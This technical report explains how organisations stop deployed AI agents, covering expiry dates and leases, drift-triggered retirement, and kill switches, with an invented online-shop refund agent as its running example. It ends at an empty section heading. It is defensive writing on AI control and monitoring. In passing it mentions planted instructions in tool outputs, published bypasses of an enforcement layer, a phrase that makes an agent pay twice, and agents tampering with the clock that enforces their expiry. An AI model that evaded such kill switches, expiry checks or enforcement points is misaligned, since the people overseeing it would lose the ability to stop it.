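# Expiry dates, drift-triggered retirement and kill switches for deployed AI agents

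## What runs, what decides automatically, and what can stop it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and other software carries it out, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or changing a database record. Organisations run these agents live, sometimes hundreds of copies at once, with no person watching each step. Eventually an agent has to be taken out of service because it is old, something around it has changed, or it is doing harm. There are three controls for this. An expiry date ends an agent's permission to run at a set time unless someone renews it. Drift-triggered retirement withdraws an agent when measurements show that its behaviour or surroundings no longer match what its owners tested. A kill switch halts agents on command and keeps them halted until an authorised person releases them.

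### What an organisation puts into service

An *artifact* is a versioned thing that an organisation puts into service and that can expire, be retired or be stopped. It may be a model, a prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads), a skill, a policy, or the bundle of these that makes up an agent. The *agent runtime* is the software that runs agents, passes on their tool calls, and starts, retries or stops them. A tool here is a function in another system that the model can call.

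Here, a "skill" is a reusable module with four parts, S = (C, π, T, R), as defined in *SoK*, a survey of 65 papers (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure that picks the actions, T is the test for when the skill has finished, and R is the interface through which an agent calls it. The procedure may be a page of plain English, a Python function or a trained controller.

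An agent's behaviour can change when any part of the bundle it runs on changes, including parts that people don't usually think of as software. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) lists the model, framework, tools, code dependencies, container image, prompt template and tool descriptions. A tool description is the short text the model uses to determine what a tool does and when to call it. Editing that text can change what the agent does without any change to the code or package versions, and conventional supply-chain scanners do not check it. The model can also change without the user doing anything, if the address the agent calls starts routing to a different model.

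Tests of skills give some evidence of how much a single part can affect an agent's performance. On SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, curated skills raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. A smaller model with curated skills could beat a larger model without them. An evaluation is therefore evidence only about the exact bundle tested. The organisation usually checks the bundle once, at deployment, and relies on that check for every later request.

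The running example is a refund agent for an online shop. Its current bundle, version 12, consists of a model rented from an outside provider, a prompt, a skill for judging refund claims, a policy that caps each refund, and tools for reading orders, paying money back and emailing customers. The shop runs 500 instances (identical copies), each taking two actions a second, for a total of 1,000 actions a second. The shop has evaluated version 12 and treats the result as valid for 90 days. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

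### Where the designs come from

The main public designs for controlling such a runtime date from 2026. Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists a policy engine, agent identities, reliability tools and a kill switch among the toolkit's packages. The toolkit was then a public preview, according to mosiddi's Microsoft blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026). It was still a preview at version 4, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an undated assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. The consultancy could cite no production deployments and reported that an independent red team had published 15 bypasses of the enforcement layer.

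Two specifications in the toolkit cover stopping agents. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) is a draft and notes that the reference implementation records quarantines without enforcing them. The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft presents as an open standard for checking agents' actions, was at version 0.3.1-beta in its published example. The toolkit also gives agents trust scores and lets higher-scoring agents do more, but the thresholds are still changing. In the April post, a score of 700 out of 1,000 opened the second-highest of four privilege levels, whereas the May draft requires more than 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, plus consensus.

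Outside Microsoft, the most detailed text on kill switches is a chapter by AEGIS (2026), part of a proposed standard for AI agent identity and access. The chapter is a version 0.1 draft, and the proposal behind it, Tannenbaum's *RFC-0019* (2026), lists one author. The chapter's many "MUST" requirements apply only to those who choose to adopt it.

The architecture papers report little about results. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a vendor, Aurite AI, whose system runs in a few private pilots, and they expressly claim no measured outcomes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports measurements of the core of a policy engine and leaves a test of the full system for later. Perhaps the most useful empirical detail comes from Oswal and Cadeddu, who disclose that one of their components, built to verify records, verified nothing for fifty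 days while its status showed as ready.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a customer writes to the shop to say that a parcel never arrived. The refund agent instance that receives the message already holds a credential, which proves which program it is. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform issues the credential based on facts about the running program that the program cannot set, and the credential expires within minutes. The model reads the message and the order, then proposes a tool call containing the refund tool's name, an order number and an amount. The proposal is only data at this stage, and no money has moved.

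The runtime sends the proposal to an *enforcement point*, where software outside the agent checks an action and can refuse it before it takes effect. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight such points, from agent start-up to shutdown. At the one just before a tool runs, the policy engine receives the tool's name, the arguments and a snapshot of the session, which can include the agent's earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data it has read. The engine returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system that also checks the state of the kill switch during the same request.

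If the verdict is "allow", the runtime calls the payment service, which transfers the money. The service's reply goes through another check because a tool's output can contain planted instructions. It then enters the model's context, where it influences the next proposal, and the loop repeats.

The check has to sit outside the agent. A rule in the prompt shares one stream of text with customers' messages and retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have written, so Microsoft calls prompts useful but unenforceable. A check inside the agent's code is stronger, but it fails when the agent's process fails, and the team that changes the agent can change the check in the same release. A network rule isn't enough either, because it can let the refund agent reach the payment service but doesn't limit which refunds the agent may pay, or for how much.

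An enforcement point delays every action. Microsoft claims that its policy engine adds less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of actions, and Tallam measured single-digit microseconds for the decision alone. Oswal and Cadeddu also count a network round trip and a durable write to a log, but don't give a total. They propose that the enforcement point fail closed, meaning that agents get a refusal when they cannot reach it. An outage of the enforcement point would then stop all 500 refund instances.

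Two gaps remain even when the check works as designed. The first is that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result, as when an agent reads a customer database and then posts to a chat channel. Tallam's architecture tracks the session to catch such sequences. Microsoft's toolkit does not connect the actions, a limitation that the project itself lists, according to Rubinlake. The second, wider gap is that an enforcement point governs only the agents whose actions pass through it, and anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) reports that Microsoft is extending its discovery software to 60 types of local agent, which suggests how many kinds a company might have to look for. If an employee of the shop runs a home-made refund script on a laptop, the shop's kill switch cannot stop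 it, and the script runs until its key to the payment service expires or somebody finds it.

### What the runtime decides on its own

An *automated decision* is any choice the runtime makes without a person. Permitting a tool call is the most visible kind, but the runtime makes many others.

| Decision | What the runtime settles | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Whether a proposed action goes ahead | Allows a refund below the ceiling |
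| Retry | Whether to repeat a failed step | Sends a payment again after a timeout |
| Route | Which instance, model or service receives a request | Moves claims to a second model provider when the usual one is slow |
| Scale | How many instances run | Goes from 500 instances to 800 during a sale |
| Promote | Whether a new version takes over more of the work | Raises version 13 from 5 percent of claims to all of them |
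| Restart | Whether to bring back an instance that has gone down | Replaces a crashed instance within seconds |
| Renew | Whether to extend a credential or permission | Issues a fresh credential before the old one lapses |

The Microsoft documents give defaults for several of these. In the hypervisor draft, the runtime allows each step five minutes and retries a failed step twice before running compensation, which undoes the completed steps in reverse order. An agent can also receive higher privileges for five minutes, or for up to an hour if it asks for longer. In Microsoft's *Agent Lifecycle Management*, a tutorial for the toolkit, credentials last at most 24 hours and the software replaces them before they expire.

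Most of these routines exist to keep a service running, so they can work against any attempt to stop it. A restart routine that checks only whether an instance is up will treat a deliberate stop as a crash and restart the instance. Scaling replaces missing capacity. Automatic renewal can extend a 24-hour credential indefinitely for an agent that nobody needs any more. A kill switch must therefore override every decision in the table.

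### A date, a measurement, an order

Writers on the subject often use "kill switch" for anything that stops an agent. Microsoft's hypervisor draft lists six reasons for a kill, including behavioural drift, a session exceeding its time limit, and a manual command from an operator. These three should be distinguished because each depends on different things working, and a backup control is of little use if it relies on the same alarm or message as the control it backs up.

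Expiry depends on a clock and an enforcement point that checks it, so it works even if nobody notices a fault and no stop message arrives. That makes it the natural remedy for neglect, which seems to be common. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, as summarised in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, warns of agents that outgrow the inventory and gather access "that's rarely revoked". Microsoft (2026) advises putting the time limit on tokens, approvals and temporary roles, and keeping the agent's identity stable. The weakness of an expiry date is that it is unrelated to how the agent behaves. If version 12 of the refund agent starts overpaying on day 3, the expiry date lets it run for 87 more days. If it is still working perfectly on day 90, it stops anyway unless someone has renewed it.

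Drift-triggered retirement can catch changes that nobody scheduled or reported. If a developer rewords the refund tool's description on day 40 and the average refund starts to rise slowly, a monitor that compares current refunds with those from the evaluation can detect the rise weeks before the expiry date, even if no one complains. Whether it does depends on the chosen measure and threshold. Microsoft's toolkit, as mosiddi describes it, restricts an agent's capabilities when more than 1 percent of its actions violate policy, and lifts the restriction once the agent recovers. Across the whole refund fleet, that threshold would allow ten violations every second. It would also miss a refund that is wrong but within policy. The restriction is also much milder than retirement, which takes the artifact out of service permanently, usually after its owners have moved its work elsewhere.

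A kill switch lets a person stop an agent because of information that isn't available to a clock or monitor. If the shop's bank calls to say that a fraud ring has found a sentence that makes the agent pay twice, a person can act at once, before the measurements have shifted, and can choose how much to halt. The AEGIS draft provides for stopping one agent, one session, or every agent that acts for a particular person or organisation, and Microsoft sells an identity service in which disabling one template shuts down all the agents made from it. But the switch does nothing until someone with the authority to use it learns of the problem and decides to act, and the refund agent takes another 1,000 actions each second while they decide. The order must then reach every enforcement point.

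## Expiry dates: permission to run that lapses unless renewed

A permission with an end date expires without anyone sending a stop order, as long as the enforcement point has a clock to check the date against. *Revocation*, which means withdrawing a permission before its end date, works only if the stop order arrives. It may not arrive if the network is down, the enforcement point is restarting, or an attacker is holding the message back, and the sender may never learn that it didn't.

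### Leases

Engineers of distributed file systems met this problem in the 1980s. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and a copy went stale whenever someone changed the original. In some systems, the workstation checked with the server every time it used a copy, which was safe but slow. In the later version of the Andrew file system, the server notified workstations of changes instead. If a notification failed, a workstation could keep using the old file, so workstations also polled the server every ten minutes to limit the damage.

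Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that a computer hold a cached copy of a file under a *lease*, which gives its holder specified rights for a limited period. In their example, a workstation takes a 10-second lease on a typesetting program and can run its own copy during that time without checking with the server. When someone installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder to approve the change. If one of them doesn't respond, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change, because the workstation no longer has the right to use its copy. Gray and Cheriton describe this as the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

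Gray and Cheriton estimated that short leases would add little server traffic. Using a record of file accesses from one workstation, they calculated that a 10-second lease would cut checking traffic to about a tenth of what a check at every access would cause, and that total server traffic would be within 5 percent of the level with leases that never ended. The record covered only software development work, and they had little experience yet of leases in live operation.

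### Signatures and certificates that expire

Gray and Cheriton assumed that messages go missing by accident. Software updates are a harder case, because an attacker may want to prevent a computer from detecting that its software is out of date. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker answers each request for updates with old files that the computer has already received. The files carry genuine signatures, so checking the signatures alone does not reveal the attack.

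Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, found that several updaters of the time, including those of Ubuntu and CentOS, had no protection against this. They also describe an August 2008 attack in which an attacker got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, signed with Red Hat's key. Red Hat believed that the key was safe, but it had no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting the signed packages.

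Samuel and colleagues' remedy, The Update Framework, combines both kinds of withdrawal. They call a message telling clients to stop trusting a key *explicit revocation*, and expiry *implicit revocation*. Every file that describes the available updates has an expiry date, after which clients refuse it. An attacker can replay old files only until the first of them expires.

The framework uses different lifetimes for different files. The timestamp file, which shows which release is the latest, should last only a day or two if the download servers synchronise daily. The root file, which lists the keys that clients should trust, can last for years. A short life for the root file would weaken security, because operators would have to take its keys out of storage more often and each use exposes them to theft. Operators also choose values in between. The example in Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Updating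 The Update Framework metadata files* sets the root file to expire in 26 weeks.

Web certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site, have moved the same way. Browsers can check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, but many accept the certificate if they get no response, so an attacker who can block the check can keep using a stolen certificate until it expires. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime in steps. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

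### How long a bad agent keeps running

A simple formula shows how much an expiry date is worth. Suppose that version 12 of the refund agent has a lifetime of T and proves bad at some moment during it. The shop sends a revocation at once. With probability q the message arrives, after a delay d, and the agent runs for d longer. With probability 1 − q it never arrives, and the agent runs until it expires. If the fault is equally likely to come to light at any point in the lifetime, the time remaining is T/2 on average. The expected exposure is therefore

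E = q·d + (1 − q)·T/2

As an illustration with invented values, suppose q is 0.98 and d is 1 minute. With a 90-day lifetime, the second term is 0.02 × 45 days, or 21.6 hours, and the first term adds less than a minute. A one-day lifetime reduces the second term to 14.4 minutes and the total to about 15 minutes.

The average of 21.6 hours is misleading because the agent stops after a minute in 98 cases out of 100 and runs for 45 days on average, and up to 90, in the other two. A larger fleet makes it more likely that at least one instance misses the message. If each of the shop's 500 instances independently has a 2 percent chance of missing it, ten will miss it on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 24,000. Ten instances taking two actions a second would take about 78 million actions in 45 days. With one-day lifetimes, they would run for 12 hours on average and take 864,000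 actions.

The two terms are equal when T = 2qd/(1 − q), which is 98 minutes in this example. At shorter lifetimes, most of the exposure comes from the minute that a successful revocation takes, so shortening the lifetime further removes little of the exposure.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and some of them fail in just the cases that matter most:

- E starts when the shop learns of the fault. All the harm done before then comes on top.
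- The fault has nothing to do with whether the message arrives. In a freeze attack q is zero, and E becomes T/2: 45 days with the long lifetime, 12 hours with the short one.
- The timing is random. An attacker who strikes just after a renewal gets nearly the whole of T, twice the average.
- The delay is short compared with the lifetime. If T is only a few minutes, some permissions will expire before the revocation arrives, and the first term becomes q·(d − d²/2T).
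- Nobody renews the permission in the meantime. If the runtime renews it automatically, T has no end and the second term has no limit.

### Lifetimes from seconds to months

An agent needs several permissions at once, and each can have its own lifetime. The shop's own figures in this table are invented.

| What expires | Lifetime | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for one action | 30 seconds at the shop | The policy engine decides again |
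| Credential | 10 minutes at the shop | The program proves again what it is |
| Temporary privilege | 5 minutes by default, 1 hour at most in Microsoft's draft | The agent makes a new request |
| Session | 1 hour by default, 7 days at most in the same draft | The runtime opens a new session |
| Human approval | 4 hours at the shop | A person looks at the case again |
| Evaluation | 90 days at the shop | The shop tests the bundle again |
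| Model version | Set by the provider | The shop moves to another model |

The shortest of these protects against facts that change between a decision and the action. Suppose the policy engine allows a refund at 10:00, the payment service is down, and the runtime keeps retrying until 14:00. By then the parcel may have turned up. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a control layer that handles this with a signed permit. The permit contains a fingerprint of the exact action and a validity window with a start and an end, and it can be good for one use only. The software that carries out the action must check the permit at that moment. If the window has closed, the policy engine has to decide again. (A job that starts inside the window and finishes outside it raises separate questions, which belong with unfinished work.)

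Fatmi's permits also become invalid before their expiry time if the policy or the system's state changes. Each permit contains the policy version and a digest of the system's state at the time of the decision, so a permit issued under one refund ceiling stops working when the ceiling changes. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, all 10,000 attempts to reuse a permit for a different action failed, as did all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. Half of the decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds, so requesting a new permit adds little delay. The tests used synthetic requests to a prototype, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how well it would work in a company with older systems attached.

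A human approval can become outdated, as a permit can. In Fatmi's design, an action that needs a person's consent waits for it, and the wait can time out. If the person consents, the policy engine makes a fresh decision, treating the consent as one more fact. A manager's approval at 9:00 is therefore not enough to release a refund if the customer reached the monthly limit at 9:30.

Microsoft's draft doesn't let an agent hold two temporary privileges in one session. A routine called "tick" finds and removes expired privileges. If an implementation relied on this routine alone, a privilege would outlast its expiry date whenever the routine stalled. It is safer to check whether a privilege has expired each time the agent uses it.

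Lifetimes can be measured in uses as well as time. Samuel and colleagues mention keys that clients trust only for a set number of uses. The shop could let version 12 run for 90 days or until it has paid a set number of refunds, whichever comes first. An agent stuck in a loop of paying refunds would then use up its permission early.

When permissions depend on each other, the earliest expiry should apply. In Tallam's architecture, one agent can delegate work to another, and each permission along the chain has its own lifetime. The last agent can do something only if every permission in the chain allows it and none has expired. The same rule should apply across the rows of the table. If the shop's identity service keeps issuing 10-minute credentials after the 90-day evaluation has lapsed, the evaluation's expiry date has no effect, so the service has to check that date every time it issues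 a credential.

### Dates set by the model provider

The shop does not control one date on the list, the date when the company that rents out the model withdraws it. After that date, requests to the model fail. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API in July, three months later. At the end of June 2025 Anthropic scheduled Claude 3 Opus for retirement in January 2026, about six months later. Anthropic's policy at the time was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

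The date on which a provider withdraws a model is unusually hard to evade, because the provider enforces it on its own servers. But the provider picks the date for its own reasons, such as the cost of running old models, so it doesn't show whether the refund agent still works well. It can also fall before the shop's own expiry date. If the provider withdraws the model on day 70, version 12 expires then, even though its evaluation is valid until day 90. With 60 days' notice, the shop learns of this on day 10 and has 60 days to choose a replacement, build version 13 and test it.

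The shop should also decide in advance what its runtime does on that day. A routing rule that switches to another model when requests fail would keep processing refunds, but with a combination nobody has tested. A safer rule would treat the withdrawal as an expiry of the whole bundle and send new claims to staff.

### What a renewal should require

A renewal repeats the original decision to let the agent run, so it should rest on equally fresh evidence. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, gives the example of an agent that is authorized to make a bank transfer after a check of the recipient's account. The bank then flags the account before the transfer happens. The earlier check was correct, but it no longer justifies the payment. Fernandez concludes that an agent has authority at any given moment only if the system works it out again from current facts.

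Taken literally, this means a lifetime of zero and a complete check before every action, like the old file systems that contacted the server at every use. Fernandez supports this with a theorem showing that a system will eventually act without authority if it doesn't recompute that authority and the facts keep changing. The proof assumes that the relevant facts change for the worse at some point, but the choice of a lifetime depends on how soon that is likely to happen, which the theorem doesn't address. A check of an account's status takes milliseconds and can run before each payment, but a full evaluation of a refund agent may take days.

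Two features of Fernandez's scheme would also suit slower renewals. First, past approvals may suggest what to check but can never count as grounds for a new approval. Second, if a required fact is missing or too uncertain, the system neither approves nor refuses, but halts, looks for the missing information and tries again. For the shop, this would apply if the renewal date arrived while the evaluation was still running. Version 12 would have to wait because the shop would have no current evidence that it is good, even though it had no evidence that it is bad.

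A reasonable renewal of version 12 would begin by comparing every part of the running bundle with the bundle the shop tested, including the model behind the provider's address and the text of the tool descriptions. The shop would then repeat the evaluation on recent claims, since customers and fraudsters change even when the software doesn't. A named owner would have to confirm that the shop still needs the agent and that no serious incident remains open. The owner could also remove any permissions the agent hadn't used in the past 90 days. Records from drift monitoring, a separate control that runs between renewals, are useful evidence for the renewal.

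Automatic renewal defeats the purpose of an expiry date if a request is all it takes. Gray and Cheriton noticed that if a workstation extends its file leases before they run out, it keeps extending them even when it is idle and nobody is reading the files. An abandoned agent whose credentials renew themselves likewise keeps its permission to run. Renewal may take only one command, as in Red Hat's instructions for giving three of The Update Framework's files new expiry dates. If a company runs that command on a timer, the files will expire only if the timer breaks.

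Still, people can't approve a new credential for 500 instances every ten minutes. The Update Framework allows its timestamp file to renew automatically, using a key that may sit on an exposed server, because a thief with only that key could hide new updates for a while but couldn't introduce malicious ones. The files that determine what clients may install need keys that people guard more closely. The shop can likewise automate credential renewal completely, provided that each renewal checks the evaluation date and only a person with fresh test results can change that date.

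Many organisations add a grace period, during which an expired permission still works. If everyone can count on it, it just lengthens the permission's lifetime. Adding seven days to the 90-day lifetime in the earlier example raises the expected exposure from 21.6 hours to about 23.3. Warnings before the expiry date also give people time to renew, without the extra exposure. If the shop still wants a grace period, it can limit what the agent may do during it. For a week after the date, version 12 might look up orders and draft replies but make no payments.

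### Clocks and heartbeats

Expiry relies on clocks instead of on a message being delivered. Gray and Cheriton worked out which clock errors are dangerous. If the enforcement point's clock runs slow, it accepts permissions that have already expired by the issuer's clock. If the issuer's clock runs fast, the issuer treats old permissions as expired too early. The shop might then start version 13 while some copies of version 12 are still paying the same claims. Errors in the opposite directions are safe and cause only some unnecessary renewals.

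The holder should therefore treat its lease as shorter than the issuer does. In Gray and Cheriton's model, the usable term is the granted term minus the grant's transit time and an allowance for clock error. With a 10-second lease, 0.1 seconds of transit and 0.5 seconds of possible clock error, the holder should stop after 9.4 seconds. If the clocks can't be synchronized, the issuer can state the term as a duration, which only requires the clocks to tick at nearly the same rate. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set a computer's clock back can hide the fact that a file has expired. For the same reason, an agent must not be able to change the clock that its enforcement point reads.

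A *heartbeat* is a very short lease. A central service keeps sending messages that let the agent continue, rather than sending one when it should stop, and the agent's permission ends when the messages cease. Gray and Cheriton used this for files that many workstations shared. The server regularly sent everyone an extension for a whole group of files. To change a file, the server left it out of the next extension and waited for the old lease to run out. It didn't have to contact each workstation or even know which ones held a copy. The shop could withdraw version 12 from all 500 instances the same way, by leaving it out of the next heartbeat.

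Renewing leases adds a moderate amount of network traffic. Suppose a fleet has 500 instances that each take two actions a second, and each instance has its own enforcement point, which needs the central service's confirmation that version 12 may run. Asking before every action takes a request and a reply, or 2,000 messages a second across the fleet. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the number of messages a second is 2NR/(1 + Rt), where N is the number of lease holders, R is the number of actions each takes a second, and t is the lease length in seconds. With 10-second leases, that comes to about 95 messages a second. One-minute leases would reduce it to about 17, but an instance that had lost contact could then run for a minute instead of ten seconds.

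Later work reduced the traffic further by combining long and short terms. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues gave each client long leases on individual files and a short lease on the whole group, and required both. In a simulation based on recorded web accesses, this could reduce server message traffic by 40 percent. An agent with a 90-day evaluation and a 10-second heartbeat has the same structure. The evaluation limits how old the evidence can get, and the heartbeat limits how long an instance can run after losing contact.

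Agents that need a heartbeat to keep running depend on whatever sends it. If the central service is down for more than ten seconds, all 500 instances stop, even if they are working properly. Restarting the service after a crash also requires care, because leases it granted earlier may still be running. Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution is for the service to store the length of the longest lease it ever grants and, after restarting, wait that long before treating any earlier lease as expired.

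### Outages caused by expiry

The usual objection to expiry, that it breaks working systems, is correct. On 6 December 2018, tens of millions of mobile customers lost service, including those of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan. Ericsson, which supplied equipment to both networks, traced the failure mainly to an expired certificate in its software. Nobody had attacked the certificate, and the equipment could otherwise carry calls and data, but nobody had dealt with the certificate before it expired.

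Long lifetimes make such accidents more likely, because people forget a task that comes up every few years, and the person who set the date may have left. If the task comes up every month, somebody has automated it or written it down, and colleagues still remember how it works when it fails. The shop can also reduce the risk by giving each date an owner, sending warnings well ahead, and staggering the expiry of its 500 credentials. It can also choose what happens at expiry. If claims go to a staff queue when version 12 lapses, customers wait longer for refunds, but the shop stays open.

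The rest of the answer is that the cost of renewals and the cost of exposure pull in opposite directions, so a best lifetime exists somewhere between them. Let each renewal cost c, including staff time and the risk of an accidental stop. Let faults occur at a rate λ per day, and let an agent that escapes revocation do harm worth h per day. The daily cost that depends on the lifetime is

c/T + λ·h·(1 − q)·T/2

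which is lowest at T = √(2c/(λ·h·(1 − q))). With a renewal cost of $2,000, one fault a year, harm of $5,000 a day and q = 0.98, the best lifetime is about 121 days. If stop messages fail four times as often, it falls to about 60 days. If automated testing makes a renewal 100 times cheaper, it falls to 12. The figures are invented and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the square root is informative. A shop that isn't sure whether the harm would be $5,000 a day or $20,000 should change its answer only by a factor of two.

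The formula assumes that stopping an agent is safe and causes little disruption. That's roughly true for the refund agent. But if an agent that adjusts the cooling in a cold store is cut off when it expires, everything inside could spoil. Such an agent needs a fallback, such as a fixed temperature setting, before its owners give it an expiry date.

### Launch flags and kill switches

Software teams already use expiry dates on *feature toggles*, which are settings that turn a piece of software on or off without a new release. Many toggles exist only to launch something gradually. The shop might use one to send 5 percent of claims to version 13 while version 12 handles the rest. Once version 13 has taken over, the toggle is no longer needed but still works, so someone who flips it by mistake a year later brings back version 12, which the shop believes it has retired. Some teams prevent this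 with a "time bomb", which makes an automated test fail or stops the program from starting if the toggle still exists after a set date.

A kill switch should have no expiry date, even though it may look like the same kind of setting in the code. The shop may need it at any time, and years without use are no sign that it has become unnecessary. Regular drills can show whether it still works, but nobody would learn anything useful from disabling it on a set date.

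The halt that a kill switch imposes must not expire. A lapsed permission restricts the agent, but a lapsed prohibition lets it do more without anyone having decided that it should. In Microsoft's draft, a quarantine, which isolates a misbehaving agent, ends after five minutes by default. The draft also lists an exceeded quarantine period among the grounds for killing the agent, which would be safer than releasing it. If the agent were released, a fraud ring that had found a way to trigger double refunds would only have to wait five minutes and try again.

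## Retirement triggered by drift

An expiry date stops version 12 of the refund agent on day 90, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Drift monitoring checks for evidence that something has gone wrong. *Drift* is a change in an artifact's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes its earlier evaluation a poor guide, and it can happen even when every file in the bundle stays the same. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, attributes stale skill libraries to changes in tasks, tools, underlying models and safety constraints.

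### What can change around an artifact

The mix of inputs can change. After a postal strike, many more of the shop's customers report missing parcels. Version 12's error rate on each kind of claim may be the same as before, but if that rate is highest for missing parcels, the overall error rate rises.

The task itself can change, making a previously correct answer wrong. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, version 12 will keep refusing customers who write on day 45 until someone updates its policy. The claims look like last month's, so a monitor that compares inputs won't detect the change.

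The owners of tools and websites decide when to change them. A payment service may rename a field in its replies, or a parcel carrier may redesign its tracking page.

The model can also change under the same name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of an endpoint (the address where a provider serves a model) labelled gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Its configuration today may not be the one that somebody evaluated last month, even if the provider regards it as the same model. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to its next token (a word or piece of a word) and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. Two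 providers refused to discuss the suspected changes, though one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

A customer who can't get those probabilities can still test for a change in the model. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts where several next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters which one comes out. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only a model's output. Its prompts are specific to one endpoint and may need replacing after each change, so *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set for every endpoint. An alarm from either method shows that the model's output has changed, but the change may not affect refunds.

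### Why an unchanged skill can fail

Whoever writes a skill makes assumptions about its surroundings. Suppose the shop's refund skill has the agent look up the parcel and read a field called "delivered_at". If the carrier renames the field, the agent finds no delivery date and may conclude that the parcel never arrived and issue a refund. The skill hasn't changed, and no error message appears.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such an assumption a *contract* and presents SkillGuard, a program that checks whether a skill's contracts still hold. SkillGuard first lists everything in the skill that refers to the outside world, such as web addresses, package versions and login methods. A language model then marks each item as operational if the skill depends on it and incidental otherwise. For example, a version number is operational in an installation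 command but incidental in a comment. SkillGuard checks only the operational items, using either a list of known changes or live sources such as package registries.

The benchmark has 880 cases built from existing skills. In 281 of them, something the skill relies on has changed. A language model invented 174 of these changes, and the other 107 really happened. The remaining 599 cases are controls with no harmful change, including 250 where a value changed in a way that doesn't matter.

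| Method | Drift found | False alarms on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every address and version | 30% | 40% |
| Scanning declared dependencies | 11% | 10% |
| Extracting contracts in a single pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases. This is strong evidence, but the 95 percent confidence interval reaches 0.6 percent, which would mean about one false alarm a day for an organisation that checks 200 skills daily. SkillGuard found 24 to 76 percent of drift, depending on which of five language models it used. With the best model, it caught all changes of web address or version but only 60 to 67 percent of changes in configuration or data format. Running each skill would catch more, but this requires a complete test environment.

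Fan and colleagues also used SkillGuard to scan 49 real skills, after recording which ones had drifted. It flagged 12 of the 22 skills recorded as drifted, plus two others that a later review found had also drifted.

A stale skill often needs repair more than retirement. A language model fixed stale skills 10 percent of the time when told only that they were out of date, 60 percent when given a plain description of the change, and 78 percent when shown the broken contract. The sample was too small to show that the contract worked better than the description. All three repairs attempted after a login method changed failed.

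### A web agent after an upgrade

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) measures what happens when agents reuse old procedures in new environments. Its system stores each procedure as a notebook. A step can have a plain-English instruction, code that does the same thing, and checks to run before and after. If the code fails its checks, the agent follows the instruction instead. If that fails too, the agent works from only a statement of the step's purpose.

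The researchers let three systems learn from 180 tasks on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. They then froze what each had learned and ran the tasks on versions 16 and 18. As a control, they also started each system fresh on the new versions. The two rival systems give the model written memories of earlier tasks.

| System | Version 18, fresh start | Version 18, with version 15 knowledge |
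|---|---|---|
| AWM | 88 of 180 | 62 of 180 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 of 180 | 70 of 180 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 of 180 | 111 of 180 |

When they started fresh, all three did better on the new website than on version 15, so the old memories caused the loss, not a harder website. El Hattami and colleagues conclude from the logs that these memories often contained details, such as button identifiers, that no longer matched the page. SKILL.nb's fallback avoided the loss but didn't improve on a fresh start.

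In a separate test, the systems tried to repair procedures that had failed. SKILL.nb recovered 72.9 percent of them, and in 4.2 percent of cases it broke something that had worked before. One rival recovered 58 percent and broke something in 17 percent of cases, and the other recovered 63 percent and broke something in 15 percent.

SKILL.nb also has a rule for retirement, based on how much repair a procedure has needed:

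ρ = (1/n) · Σ min(1, rᵢ / r_max)

Here n is the number of steps, rᵢ is the total number of tokens used by all accepted repairs to step i, and r_max is the most tokens used by any single repair in the calibration records. The cap at 1 limits how much one troublesome step can raise ρ. If two steps out of five have reached the cap and the others have never needed repair, ρ is 0.4. Crossing the threshold starts a review but does not automatically retire the procedure. A retired procedure disappears from the agent's search results, but the system keeps it for analysis and rollback.

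The GitLab test provides little evidence about this rule, because the researchers restored the old state before every task and discarded updates afterwards. It covers only one application on a benchmark, and even SKILL.nb failed more than a third of the tasks.

### Two tests on the refund agent

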